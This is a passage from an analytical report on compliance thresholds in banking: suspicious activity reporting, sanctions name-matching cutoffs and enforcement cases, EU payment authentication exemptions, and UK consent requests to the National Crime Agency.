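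Raising the dollar threshold is also a poor remedy for defensive reporting. It removes reports about small payments, however suspicious, and keeps reports about large payments that a bank files only to protect itself. A bank would stop reporting a highly suspicious $6,000 payment before a slightly suspicious $60,000 one.

### The dispute over FinCEN's figures

FinCEN publishes yearly figures on how agencies use the reports. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) summarises those for fiscal year 2024, when financial institutions filed 4.7 million SARs and 20.5 million reports on cash transactions. Over the previous two years, more than 87% of the investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recommended for prosecution had a related filing. A related filing may have contributed nothing to the case, though, because with 25 million reports a year, a suspect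 who handles a lot of cash will often have one anyway.

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Anthony (2026) criticizes the figures for fiscal year 2025. He points out that only 11.7% of IRS criminal investigations started from SARs, and 9.2% from cash reports. FinCEN did not give the number of investigations, so he estimates it at 2,631 from earlier years and concludes that the 28.7 million reports started only about 275.

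The 275 appears to be a mistake. It matches the average of the two percentages, but the number of investigations started by either kind of report should be closer to their sum, or about 550 if no investigation started from both. SARs alone would account for about 308. The total number of investigations also covers only the IRS, and most of the 28.7 million reports are cash reports, which banks must file whether or not they suspect anything. Dividing one number by the other is therefore a poor way to judge SARs.

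Anthony's criticism of FinCEN's surveys is stronger. The 90% figure that FinCEN presents under the heading of effectiveness is the share of surveyed officials who said they valued the data. Officials who get the data for free have little reason to call it worthless. FinCEN warns that response rates below 80% may limit the usefulness of its survey results. Its report also leaves out the cost to financial institutions, for which Anthony cites an estimate of $59 billion a year.

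He also argues that if reports mostly help after an investigation has begun, the government could get the same records with a warrant. This would protect customers' privacy better. But an investigator has to know which bank to ask, and a SAR can reveal an account the investigator didn't know about. In GAO's survey, an estimated 47% of staff could not have obtained the information in the reports from another source.

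Neither side's figures show whether banks should file fewer SARs, because the figures describe reports in general and the answer depends on the weakest ones. Suppose investigators find 100 of a bank's 1,000 SARs useful. If only two of those 100 are among the 300 SARs that the bank considered least suspicious, it could stop filing those 300 and investigators would lose little useful information. If 30 are, the bank should probably keep filing them. FinCEN already records which SARs agencies open, so it could begin to answer the question if banks rated how strong their suspicion was in each report.

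### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued answers to frequently asked questions about SARs, with the stated aim of stopping institutions from wasting resources on work that gives law enforcement no critical information. Butler's article describes recent FinCEN guidance, apparently the same document, that gives banks more flexibility over repeat reports on continuing activity. Richards expects no change in the published counts of original SARs, which exclude repeat reports.

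The larger reform is the rule FinCEN proposed in April 2026. In its explanation of the rule, FinCEN (2026) accepts that a financial institution cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. A programme can therefore be effective even if criminals occasionally misuse the bank in minor ways.

Under the proposal, regulators could still act against any bank that failed to set up a proper programme. Once a bank had set one up, they could take major action over how it ran the programme only for "significant or systemic" failures. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before a significant supervisory action and consider its views. FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs" that meet the rule only on their face. A programme would not count as reasonably designed if the bank's own tests showed that a type of customer was high-risk and the bank kept treating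 it as low-risk.

In Takáts's terms, the rule would lower the expected penalty for an isolated miss, which should make defensive reports less attractive. But it would add no fee or penalty for needless reports, so a compliance officer could still file whenever in doubt. The rule also doesn't define how many misses would count as systemic. State regulators and federal prosecutors could presumably still take a stricter view.

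The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking regulators' proposals in April but issued its own in July 2026. Under that proposal, it would also focus on significant or systemic failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. None of these proposals appears to be final. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster dated 26 October, still calls them proposed rules, more than four months after the comment period on FinCEN's proposal closed.

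In a joint statement in September 2026, regulators confirmed that bank staff may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money, as long as they don't reveal that a SAR exists. This was already lawful, but the statement may help banks that had been afraid to ask resolve some alerts without filing a report, for example by learning that a strange transfer was for a house purchase.

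### Cheaper reports and AI drafting

Banks are beginning to use AI agents that take a case from the first check to the finished report. With them, a small team that handles a few cases a week might handle dozens. Butler's article predicts that this will cause a surge in SARs over the next two to four years. Financial institutions filed more than 4.1 million original SARs in 2025, not counting repeat and corrected filings. Richards expects more reports, but not necessarily better ones. This is a forecast without data, but Takáts warned in 2006 that technology could lead to crying wolf by making reports cheaper.

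In the earlier example from his model, a report cost $100 and monitoring cost $10. Suppose AI drafting cuts the cost of a report to $3 and changes nothing else. The bank will now report everything if the fine exceeds about $2,050, but it won't monitor unless the fine is at least about $2,500, so no fine produces selective reporting any more. A fee of $97 per report would restore the original position.

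If AI also cut the cost of monitoring to $1, fines between about $410 and $2,050 would work again. But regulators would have to cut their fines drastically, since the $60,000 fine that worked before would now lead the bank to report everything. More accurate monitoring would give the bank less reason to do so, because it would be more confident that a transaction with a low signal was harmless. The effect of AI therefore depends on whether banks use it mainly to investigate better or to write reports faster.

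A real report will probably cost more than $3 as long as a person has to check and approve each draft. How much more depends on how carefully that person reads, and a bank that fears only missed reports has little reason to pay for careful reading of unnecessary ones.

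## Sanctions screening under strict liability

FinCEN accepts that a bank cannot detect every case of money laundering, but even a careful bank breaks sanctions law if it moves money for a listed person. This is because the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that keeps the American sanctions lists, enforces its rules on a strict liability basis, as the consultancy Kaufman Rossin notes. Still, the penalties in actual cases suggest that a bank need not investigate every name that even slightly resembles a listed one. Most of the failures behind those penalties had causes that a lower cutoff for name matches would not have fixed.

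### How software compares names

A list entry for a person usually gives a main name, known aliases, dates of birth and a nationality. Screening software first normalises the customer's name and the listed names by removing differences that carry no information, such as capitalisation, accents and punctuation. It then calculates how similar the names are and raises an alert if the similarity reaches the cutoff.

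Many of the hardest differences between names come from transliteration, or writing a name in another alphabet. A Russian or Arabic name can have several correct spellings in Latin letters, and a passport may use one that the sanctions list does not.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes the usual measures of similarity between names. Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into the other. Jaro-Winkler similarity counts matching characters and gives more weight to the start of a name. Token measures split names into words, so that "Volkov, Sergei" matches "Sergei Volkov". OFAC's own search tool uses edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a comparison of how names sound.

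Edit distance becomes a score from 0 to 100 with the formula

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer name).

Suppose a sanctions list includes Sergei Volkov, an invented man whose name has 13 characters including the space. The table compares his name with the names of seven bank customers.

| Customer's name | Edits | Similarity | Who the customer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Volkov | 1 | 92 | The listed man |
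| Sergey Wolkow | 3 | 77 | The listed man, with another passport |
| Sergei Popov | 3 | 77 | A stranger |
| Sergei Kozlov | 3 | 77 | A stranger |
| Sergei Belov | 3 | 77 | A stranger |
| Sergei Orlov | 3 | 77 | A stranger |
| Andrei Volkov | 4 | 69 | A stranger |

With a cutoff of 85, the bank catches Sergey Volkov but misses Sergey Wolkow. If it lowers the cutoff to 75, it catches both spellings but also flags four strangers. No cutoff catches Wolkow without also flagging the four strangers, because all five names score 77.

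Better normalisation can separate the listed man from the four strangers. If the software changes every "y" to "i" and every "w" to "v" before comparing, both of his spellings score 100 and the strangers still score 77. The bank can then go back to a cutoff of 85. However, someone has to write these rules for each language, and they make some different names look alike.

Company names cause similar trouble. In one of Allen and Hatfield's examples, "N.P.C. Int'l" is the same company as "NPC International", and "NVC International" is a different one. After the software removes capitals and punctuation, edit distance gives "N.P.C. Int'l" a similarity score of 47 and "NVC International" a score of 94. A bank would have to configure the software to treat "Int'l" as "International", because any cutoff low enough to match the right company would also match the wrong one.

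In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) measured how often a cutoff of 85 finds listed people. The test used 7,103 entries for people on the UK and EU lists and 12,200 artificial bank customers, 1,200 of whom were listed people under various spellings. Token matching on normalised names found every listed person who used an exact name, an alias or a different word order, and 99% of those whose names contained typing errors. For names in Turkish spelling, it found 90.5% of Russian and other Cyrillic names but only 69% of Arabic names, such as Abd al-Rahman spelled as Abdurrahman.

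Huyut then added a language model that represents each name as a list of numbers and can compare names across alphabets. This raised the two weakest results to 96% and 74%. Altogether, it found 22 more listed people and added 1,560 alerts, or about 71 for each additional person found. A real bank would get far more alerts per person found, because far fewer than a tenth of its customers are on a sanctions list.

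### Alerts for each true match

In the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 large banks, the median rate of true matches with OFAC's lists was 0.00004%, or 4 in 10 million. The banks screened wire transfers, customers' accounts and the accounts of related parties, and the rate appears to be a share of all these items, not of alerts. The published summary does not separate wires from accounts or specify whether an account checked every day counts once or many times.

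At that rate, a bank finds one true match in every 2.5 million items. If its software flags 1% of items, staff review 25,000 alerts for each true match. At five minutes an alert, this takes about 2,080 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If the bank loosens its matching until the software flags 20% of items, staff review 500,000 alerts to find the same true match, which takes about 20 years' work. The looser setting may also find someone the stricter one missed, but the survey counts only the matches that banks found, so it can't show how many they missed.

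Some institutions do work at high alert rates. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that their institution screens hundreds of thousands of transactions a day and gets 40,000 to 50,000 hits (openparliament.ca). Staff have to clear the payments by five o'clock. If each hit took two minutes, 45,000 hits would take 1,500 hours, or a full day's work for 200 people. If the institution screened 500,000 transactions a day and had the survey's true-match rate, those 200 people together would find one listed party a week.

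Screening may still be useful despite such a low rate, because people on sanctions lists have good reason to avoid banks that would recognise them.

### Clearing alerts with dates and language models

A bank can reduce the work of clearing alerts without raising the cutoff by checking other facts about the customer. In Huyut's test, name matching flagged 135.5 harmless customers for every 1,000 screened. A bank should expect a lower rate, because Huyut deliberately included many people with names like those on the lists. Dismissing alerts when the customer's date of birth clearly conflicted with every date in the list entry left 24.4 harmless customers flagged per 1,000.

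The rule allowed for small errors, such as a swapped day and month. A stricter rule that required an exact date saved no work, and it missed 49% of the listed people it should have caught because Huyut had given half of them a slightly wrong date.

Huyut also gave the alerts to three language models that a bank could run on its own computers. The models left 0.6 to 16.9 harmless customers per 1,000 for a person to investigate, fewer than the date rule did. But they dismissed 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people the matching had found.

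At first, the date rule appeared to miss about as many listed customers as the models did. Huyut then found that he had mistakenly introduced too large an error into the dates of 21 of those customers. With them excluded, the rule missed nobody, while the models still missed 1.6% to 2.2%. He concludes that a bank should use the models only after a fixed date check and should send every doubt about a name to a person.

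Allen and Hatfield got more encouraging results for companies and addresses. Across a range of cutoffs, large language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best traditional method and detected 11% more true matches. The test contained many deliberately difficult pairs, written with help from another language model, so the difference might be smaller in a bank's ordinary traffic. The models were also more than 10,000 times slower. A combined system that used traditional matching for the easy cases was almost twice as fast as the models alone and just as accurate.

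### Five failures of matching and coverage

Cobham, an electronics and defence company, bought screening software that did not work as its settings implied. In July 2014 OFAC added a Russian defence company, Joint-Stock Company Concern Almaz-Antey, to its sanctions list. Two weeks later a Cobham subsidiary checked an order for "Almaz Antey Telecom" and got no alert. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 27, 2018* (2018), Cobham had chosen the "fuzzy" setting, but the software still required every word of the search to appear in the list entry. The entry did not contain "telecom". The subsidiary's head of trade compliance relied on the result and approved a shipment worth $745,322, and Cobham later paid $87,507 over the shipment.

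The customer, Almaz Antey Telecommunications, was not on the list. The sanctions covered it because the listed company owned 51% of it. The two names were nearly the same, but no name search would have caught a subsidiary with an unrelated name. Cobham later bought a tool that shows who owns a company.

In 2015 OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps in Apple's store. Apple's records had the company as "SIS DOO", and its screening software missed the match because it did not normalise the names, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019). OFAC had also listed the company's owner, whose full name Apple held, but Apple screened only "developers" and had recorded the owner as an "account administrator". Apple kept paying for the company's apps for more than two years, and eventually paid a penalty of $466,912.

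If the software counts capitalization and full stops, turning "SIS DOO" into "SIS d.o.o." takes six edits, which gives a similarity of 40. A firm that lowered its cutoff to 40 to catch this match would also flag a huge number of unrelated names. Ignoring capitalization and full stops makes the two names identical.

OFAC (2020) found several hundred cases in which Amazon's screening software had not flagged even the correctly spelled names and addresses of listed people. The software also passed orders to "Yalta, Krimea", although US sanctions covered Crimea. One changed letter in a six-letter word reduces the similarity to 83, so even a cutoff of 85 would miss "Krimea". A list of alternative spellings or of Crimean cities would catch it. Amazon paid $134,523 in the case, which also involved orders from Iran and Syria and 362 transactions that Amazon had reported too late.

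From July 2017 to January 2023, a wrong setting at Starling Bank, a British app-based bank, limited its customer screening to people on the UK sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residence. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), this was 39 of the 3,088 people on the list, or 1.3%, so even perfect matching could not have found the rest. At least one listed person opened an account. The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for the screening failure and for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after the bank had agreed not to.

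The Bank of Scotland case of 2026 arose because sanctions software raised no alert for a spelling variant of a listed man's name. *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), from the UK Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), describes how the man opened an account in February 2023 with a British passport. Compared with the sanctions list, his name on the passport had two changed letters, one extra letter and no middle name.

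A separate check for politically exposed persons, meaning people who hold or have held important public positions, did flag him the next day. That check used a commercial list that included the spelling in his passport. The reviewer who took up the alert on 20 February found that the man was under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that the UK had removed him from its list, as the EU had. The bank did not restrict the account until 24 February, and £75,000 of the £76,000 that reached the account arrived in those last few days. OFSI fined the bank £160,000.

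A lower cutoff might have caught this man when he opened the account. Using the spelling that another department already had on file would also have caught him, without flagging every other customer with a vaguely similar name. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), a commentary on the case, advises asking whether screening can handle spelling variants and telling staff exactly when and how to escalate a concern.

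### Does strict liability require a zero cutoff?

A similarity cutoff of zero would match every customer with every listed person. Starling had 3.5 million customers in early 2023, so with 3,088 listed people, that cutoff would have produced about 10.8 billion alerts. Strict liability does not require a bank to have no customers, which is the only way to avoid all risk of a sanctions violation.

Strict liability determines whether a firm has broken the law, but the penalty still depends heavily on how the firm behaved. OFAC's Enforcement Guidelines set a base penalty based on whether the case is egregious and whether the firm reported itself. OFAC decides whether a case is egregious mainly by how wilful or reckless the firm was, what it knew and how much harm it did. It then adjusts the base penalty for other factors, including the quality of the firm's compliance programme and what the firm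 did to fix the problem. Cobham, Apple and Amazon reported themselves, and OFAC classed all three cases as non-egregious.

| Firm | Legal maximum | Base penalty | Final penalty | Final penalty as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobham | $1,990,644 | $125,010 | $87,507 | 4.4% |
| Apple | $74,331,860 | $576,434 | $466,912 | 0.6% |
| Amazon | $1,038,206,212 | $134,523 | $134,523 | 0.01% |

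Whether a case is classified as egregious affects the penalty far more than the later adjustments, which reduced Cobham's base penalty by 30% and Apple's by 19% but left Amazon's unchanged. If a firm reports a non-egregious case itself, the base penalty is half the value of the transactions, up to a limit for each violation. If the case is egregious, the base penalty is half the legal maximum. Amazon's would then have been $519 million, nearly 4,000 times what it paid.

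OFAC has a lot of discretion in deciding whether a case is egregious. It wrote that Apple's conduct showed "reckless disregard for U.S. sanctions requirements" but still classed the case as non-egregious, and other firms can't count on the same treatment.

OFSI also reduces penalties for firms that disclose breaches. Its penalty for Bank of Scotland would have been £320,000 if the bank had not promptly reported the payments. OFSI has since cut the largest discount for disclosure and cooperation from 50% to 30%. With a 30% discount, the bank's penalty would have been £224,000.

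A bank can include the penalty in the cost formula from card fraud. Suppose lowering its similarity cutoff would produce 10,000 more alerts a year, at $5 each, and the bank expects this to find one more listed customer every ten years. It would spend $500,000 for each additional customer found. If a miss led to a penalty like Cobham's, the bank would save money by leaving the cutoff alone. In an egregious case of the same size, the base penalty would be about $1 million if the bank reported itself and $2 million if it didn't, so lowering the cutoff would save money.

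But the bank's reasoning can raise the penalty. If it knows that its software misses a common spelling and leaves the gap because fixing it would cost more than the fine, it has given OFAC evidence of wilfulness. The calculation is easier to defend for gaps that the bank looked for but didn't find. The calculation also leaves out possible criminal charges and the harm from the violation, which may be much greater than the fine.

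Regulators describe the duty as one of reasonable care. In the Amazon case, OFAC advised companies to take "reasonable, risk-based steps" to configure their screening and suggested testing it routinely. The Wolfsberg Group likewise says a bank should decide how "fuzzy" to make its matching based on risk, document that decision and support it with tests. The FCA does not enforce sanctions law, but it fines banks for weak controls. It fined Starling more than the other four penalties combined, without having to show that any particular payment was illegal.

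Under strict liability, a bank can therefore still choose its cutoff by risk and doesn't have to set it at zero. But once staff know that a payment involves a listed person, they can't release it because the amount is small or the customer is valuable, as the card-fraud formula would allow. A hard ban on an AI agent's action would similarly apply however useful the action was.

### Daily customer checks in the EU

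The EU has reduced the number of alerts on instant payments by moving the sanctions check away from the moment of payment. An instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, which leaves no time for a reviewer to compare dates of birth. If software flags the payment, the bank in practice has to refuse it, and nearly all payments refused this way are harmless.

Since January 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 has required banks that offer instant payments to check all their customers against the EU's lists of people and organisations whose assets are frozen. The banks must do this at least once a day and immediately after a new listing takes effect. They may not screen the payer or the recipient against those lists again while an instant payment is under way, because each one's own bank has already done so.

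A bank has better information when it checks a customer than when it checks a payment. It knows the customer's date of birth, nationality and passport details, while a payment message may contain little more than a name and an account number. The bank also has longer than ten seconds to decide, and it can record the decision and reuse it. Suppose a harmless man shares a name with someone on the list and makes 200 instant payments a year. Screening every payment may produce 200 alerts, while screening him as a customer produces one, which a reviewer can clear using his date of birth.

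Starling's later reviews give a rough idea of the difference. It got about 48,000 alerts (1.4%) when it rechecked its 3.5 million customers in February 2023, and 795,712 alerts (20%) when it checked 3,988,143 past payments. The comparison isn't controlled, because some of the payments were cross-border, which the FCA considers much riskier than domestic ones, and the settings may have differed.

Changing the cutoff could not produce all of these benefits. With a higher cutoff for payments, the bank would wrongly refuse fewer of them but miss more spelling variants. Moving the check lets the bank keep a lower cutoff and still clear most false alerts before they delay anyone.

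Checks need to be frequent and to cover new customers. Starling checked its customers only every 14 days, and it checked new ones after they had opened an account. A customer added to the sanctions list the day after a check could have kept using the account for almost two weeks. The bank also has to reopen old decisions when the list changes, because a reviewer may have correctly cleared a customer last year, but a new entry with a similar name may refer to that customer. Starling had to change its alert system so that earlier decisions would not hide such matches.

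The EU rule covers only instant payments and only the EU's own asset-freezing lists. Banks may still screen these payments against American lists, so some banks will keep raising alerts on individual payments. Payments from outside the EU may also come from a bank that checks its customers less often.

Relying on the customer check also makes its failures more serious. Payment screening would probably not have helped in the Bank of Scotland case if it had compared the same passport spelling with the same list. It could have helped a bank like Starling, whose customer screening was misconfigured, if the payment screening itself worked. Between July 2022 and January 2023, Starling's customer screening raised no sanctions alerts on individuals, and the bank had no reports on alert numbers that would have revealed this. A bank can catch such a failure within a day by adding a few invented customers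 with listed names to its records and checking that each one raises an alert.

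## Payments checked before the money moves

Card-fraud and money-laundering alerts usually reach an investigator after the money has moved. Two European rules put a decision before the payment, just as an approval gate puts one before an AI agent's action. In the EU, customers have to confirm most online payments, but a payment provider with a low enough fraud rate can skip this step when a payment looks safe. In the UK, a bank that suspects it is about to move criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent, which the NCA nearly always gives.

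### When EU firms can skip the customer's confirmation

Strong customer authentication requires customers to prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a passcode and a fingerprint. It stops many thieves who have only a card number, but it also interrupts genuine customers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which contains the EU's detailed rules on authentication, lets a provider skip it for a remote payment that meets three conditions:

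1. The provider's fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate.
2. The amount is within the limit that goes with that reference rate.
3. A real-time check finds no warning sign, such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device, malware or a known fraud pattern.

The provider must also combine factors such as the customer's past spending and location into a risk score for each payment. The regulation does not specify a cutoff for this score, so the provider chooses one. The provider's fraud rate determines whether it may keep using the exemption.

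The table shows the limits in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017). The last two columns show each amount multiplied by its reference rate, which is the expected fraud on a payment of that size at that rate.

| Largest exempt payment | Reference rate, remote card payments | Reference rate, remote credit transfers | Expected fraud, cards | Expected fraud, transfers |
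|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% | €0.13 | €0.015 |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% | €0.15 | €0.025 |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% | €0.05 | €0.025 |

The rule requires a lower probability of fraud for larger payments, as in the cost formula for card fraud. The expected loss it allows on card payments is about the same at €100 and €250, but much lower at €500.

### How the fraud rate works

A provider's fraud rate for one type of remote payment is the value of its fraudulent payments of that type, whether or not it later recovered the money, divided by the value of all its remote payments of that type. *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, the regulation's chapter on the subject, requires the provider to calculate the rate over a rolling 90 days and to have the figures audited.

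Suppose a provider handles €1 billion of remote card payments in 90 days, and €500,000 of them are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it can exempt payments of up to €250. To exempt payments of up to €500, it would have to cut fraud to €100,000. Providers that want to interrupt fewer customers therefore have a commercial reason to improve their fraud detection.

The rate measures money, not the number of victims. The €500,000 could be 500 frauds of €1,000 or 20,000 frauds of €25. Consult Hyperion's *PSD2 risk and reward* (2017), a consultancy's article on the draft rules, pointed out that a provider could have many small frauds and still qualify.

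The rate also combines authenticated and exempt payments. Suppose 10% of a provider's payments by value are exempt, and fraud on the authenticated ones is 0.02%. Fraud on the exempt payments could reach 0.42%, seven times the reference rate for €250, before the overall rate exceeded 0.06%. The rule therefore limits fraud across the provider's whole remote card business but only loosely limits fraud among exempt payments. But combining them also prevents a provider whose authentication is easy to defeat from qualifying on the basis of a small set of very safe exempt payments.

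The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that only the provider applying the exemption must have its own rate below the reference level, so the shop's payment provider can qualify even if the cardholder's bank does not. According to another EBA answer, there was no trial period, and a provider needed a low enough rate on the day the rules took effect, 14 September 2019.

Under Article 20, a provider must tell its regulator as soon as its rate exceeds the reference level. If the rate stays above that level for two consecutive quarters, the provider loses the exemption for that band of payments. It can use the exemption again after one quarter at or below the level. For example, if a provider's card fraud rate rises from 0.05% to 0.07% and then 0.08% in successive quarters, it must stop exempting payments between €100 and €250. It can still exempt smaller payments because its rate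 is below 0.13%.

This gives a provider time to fix a temporary problem, but it also lets a bad cutoff stay in use for about six months. Late fraud reports can hide the error for longer.

### Does authentication reduce fraud?

Fraud made up about 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024, according to the EBA's (2025) announcement of a joint report with the European Central Bank. The EBA concluded that authentication remained effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially for card payments.

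Direct comparisons of authenticated and other payments are harder to interpret. In the first half of 2023, authenticated payments had lower fraud rates than the rest, most clearly for cards, according to The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments*. But Silent Eight's *The Joint EBA/ECB 2025 Payment Fraud Report*, a blog post from a compliance software vendor, mentions higher fraud rates on authenticated transactions in the newer data, although it also reports that authentication lowers fraud overall.

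Both findings can be true, because providers choose which payments to exempt. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 payments and exempts the 700,000 that look safest. Of these, 140 are fraudulent, a rate of 0.02%. Thieves attempt 1,200 frauds among the other 300,000, and authentication stops three-quarters of them. The remaining 300 still give the authenticated payments a fraud rate of about 0.1%, five times the rate on exempt payments. If the provider became better at picking safe payments to exempt, authentication would look even worse.

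Other differences bias the comparison the opposite way. Card losses are significantly higher on transactions outside the EEA, where the EU rule doesn't require authentication, according to *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. Some of that gap probably reflects thieves choosing to use stolen cards where authentication isn't required. If those places introduced it, some thieves would move again, so the gap overstates how much total fraud would fall.

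A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* notes that card frauds far outnumber frauds by other payment methods, suggesting that fraudsters may be exploiting exemptions. The number of card frauds is weak evidence of this, because it does not show how many of the fraudulent payments were exempt.

A provider could better measure how authentication affects fraud on low-risk payments by authenticating a random 5% of the payments it would normally exempt and comparing their fraud rate with that of the other 95%. It could not lawfully exempt a random sample of payments that had failed the risk check, so the effect on risky payments would remain uncertain.

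Authentication offers much less protection when a scammer persuades the customer to send the money, because the customer confirms the payment. The EBA says this kind of fraud is growing and needs other measures. A&O Shearman puts fraudulent credit transfers at €2.5 billion in 2024, up 24%, and card fraud at €1.3 billion, up 4%. The firm's other summary gives €2.2 billion for transfers.

### The new Payment Services Regulation

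The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Council adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved the text by 45 votes to two, and the full Parliament is provisionally due to vote on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which is expected to be between November 2028 and January 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026).

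Under the new regulation, if a fraudster impersonates a customer's own payment provider, the provider must refund the full loss, as long as the customer promptly reports the fraud to the provider and the police. This rule does not cover investment or romance scams, but it gives providers a stronger reason to look for signs of deception even after a customer has confirmed a payment. The EBA will also write new technical standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation* (2026), and these could change the details of the exemption. Until they apply, providers must use the existing reference rates.

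### Asking for consent in the UK

Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank can commit an offence by making a payment that it suspects involves criminal property. It can protect itself by sending the NCA a special kind of suspicious activity report (SAR), called a defence against money laundering request. Solicitors, casinos and other firms can do the same. The process has four steps:

1. The firm holds the payment, explains its suspicion and describes what it wants to do, such as let a customer pay a mortgage.
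2. The NCA has seven working days to grant or refuse the request. If it does not answer in time, the firm can assume that it has consent.
3. If the NCA refuses, a 31-day moratorium begins, during which the firm must not make the payment. Investigators can use this time to seek a court order that freezes the money, and a court can extend the moratorium.
4. If the moratorium ends without such an order, the firm can go ahead.

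Consent by silence protects customers from indefinite delay, but a backlog at the NCA would let suspicious payments through, as in the simulated queue for instant payments. The NCA does not appear close to that point. It took an average of 3.11 days to decide a request in the year to March 2024, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2023-2024*, and 2.8 days the following year, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

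The table shows requests and results for years ending in March. "Assets denied" is the NCA's term for money that investigators kept from suspects, mainly by freezing or seizing it.

| Year to March | Requests | Freezing, restraint and forfeiture orders | Assets denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 83,000 | 1,190 | £305.7 million |
| 2023 | 74,431 | 1,639 | £272.7 million |
| 2024 | 57,081 | 1,785 | £240.1 million |
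| 2025 | 57,666 | 2,048 | £382.6 million |

Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes SARs report 2020-22* (2023) gives the number of requests for 2022, and IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) gives the 2025 figures. Financial Institutions News puts assets denied in 2022 at £505.7 million, but this appears to be a misprint, since the NCA's three-year total of £818.45 million leaves £305.7 million for that year. The record total in 2025 included more than £103 million from a single request.

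The NCA refused 2,881 requests (5%) in the year to March 2024, up from 1,995 (3%) the year before. It later granted 906 of the 2,881, compared with 72 a year earlier. It attributes the rise mainly to investigators using the moratorium to look into more cases. Almost a third of the refused requests were therefore delayed for longer but eventually granted.

### What a gate achieves when nearly everything passes

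A check that approves 95% of requests can still be worthwhile if the other 5% matter enough. In the year to March 2024, the NCA initially refused 1,804 requests where it knew of no earlier investigation, and 976 of these refusals led investigators to freeze or seize a total of about £121 million. That is one such refusal for every 58 requests that firms sent, and about £2,100 per request.

Some of the benefit comes from the information in a request rather than from refusing it. Investigators also froze or seized about £32 million in cases where the NCA had granted the request and knew of no earlier investigation. An ordinary SAR might have given them the same lead without holding up a payment.

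The delays are a large burden on customers. If the roughly 54,200 requests that the NCA did not refuse each took the average time, customers waited nearly 170,000 days in total. A bank generally can't tell customers why they are waiting, because that could warn a criminal.

The figures for assets denied also need caution. The government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report* reports that SARs of all kinds contributed to £230.4 million of asset denials in the year to March 2023. This is less than the £272.7 million that the NCA credits to consent requests alone, so the two counts must use different data or definitions. Frozen money can also go back to its owner if investigators can't prove their case.

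The published figures do not show how much criminal money moved with the NCA's consent. An approval rate of 95% could mean that most of the payments were harmless, or that reviewers missed many criminal ones. The NCA could find out by investigating a random sample of granted requests in depth a few months later, much as banks investigate activity just below an alert threshold.

Firms also have reason to ask even when they expect the NCA to agree, because consent protects them from prosecution. How often they ask depends heavily on their work. In the year to March 2025, solicitors asked for consent in 59% of the SARs they filed through the NCA's new portal, while fully licensed banks did so in 5%, according to figures in the NCA's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. This is probably because a solicitor handling a house purchase knows about the payment in advance, whereas a bank often notices a suspicious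 pattern only afterwards.

### Raising the exempt amount

The UK has reduced the number of requests by exempting small payments that banks and similar firms make in running a customer's account. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) Order* (2022) describes an increase in the limit from £250 to £1,000, which took effect in January 2023. The limit rose again to £3,000 on 31 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025). A related exemption lets regulated firms return a customer's money when they end the relationship.

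After the first increase, requests fell by 23% in a year while the number of orders against assets rose by 9%. This suggests the small requests had contributed little. The increase was not the only cause of the fall, though, since requests had already dropped from about 105,000 in the year to March 2021 to about 83,000 the next year.

The government had better evidence for the second increase. In 2024 firms sent about 23,000 requests for payments between £1,000 and £3,000, roughly 40% of a normal year's total. The NCA refused 182 of them, or 0.8%. These requests led to the denial of £209,565, or 0.1% of all assets denied through such requests that year, according to a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). One speaker in the Commons debate mistook this 0.1% for the refusal rate (Hansard, *Draft Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order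 2025*, 2025).

The requests in this range therefore produced about £9 each. The average for all requests in the year to March 2025 was over £6,600, or about £4,800 without the largest case. Even a few minutes of work by a bank and an NCA officer probably costs more than £9, before counting the customer's wait. The case for the increase is strong if only money is considered.

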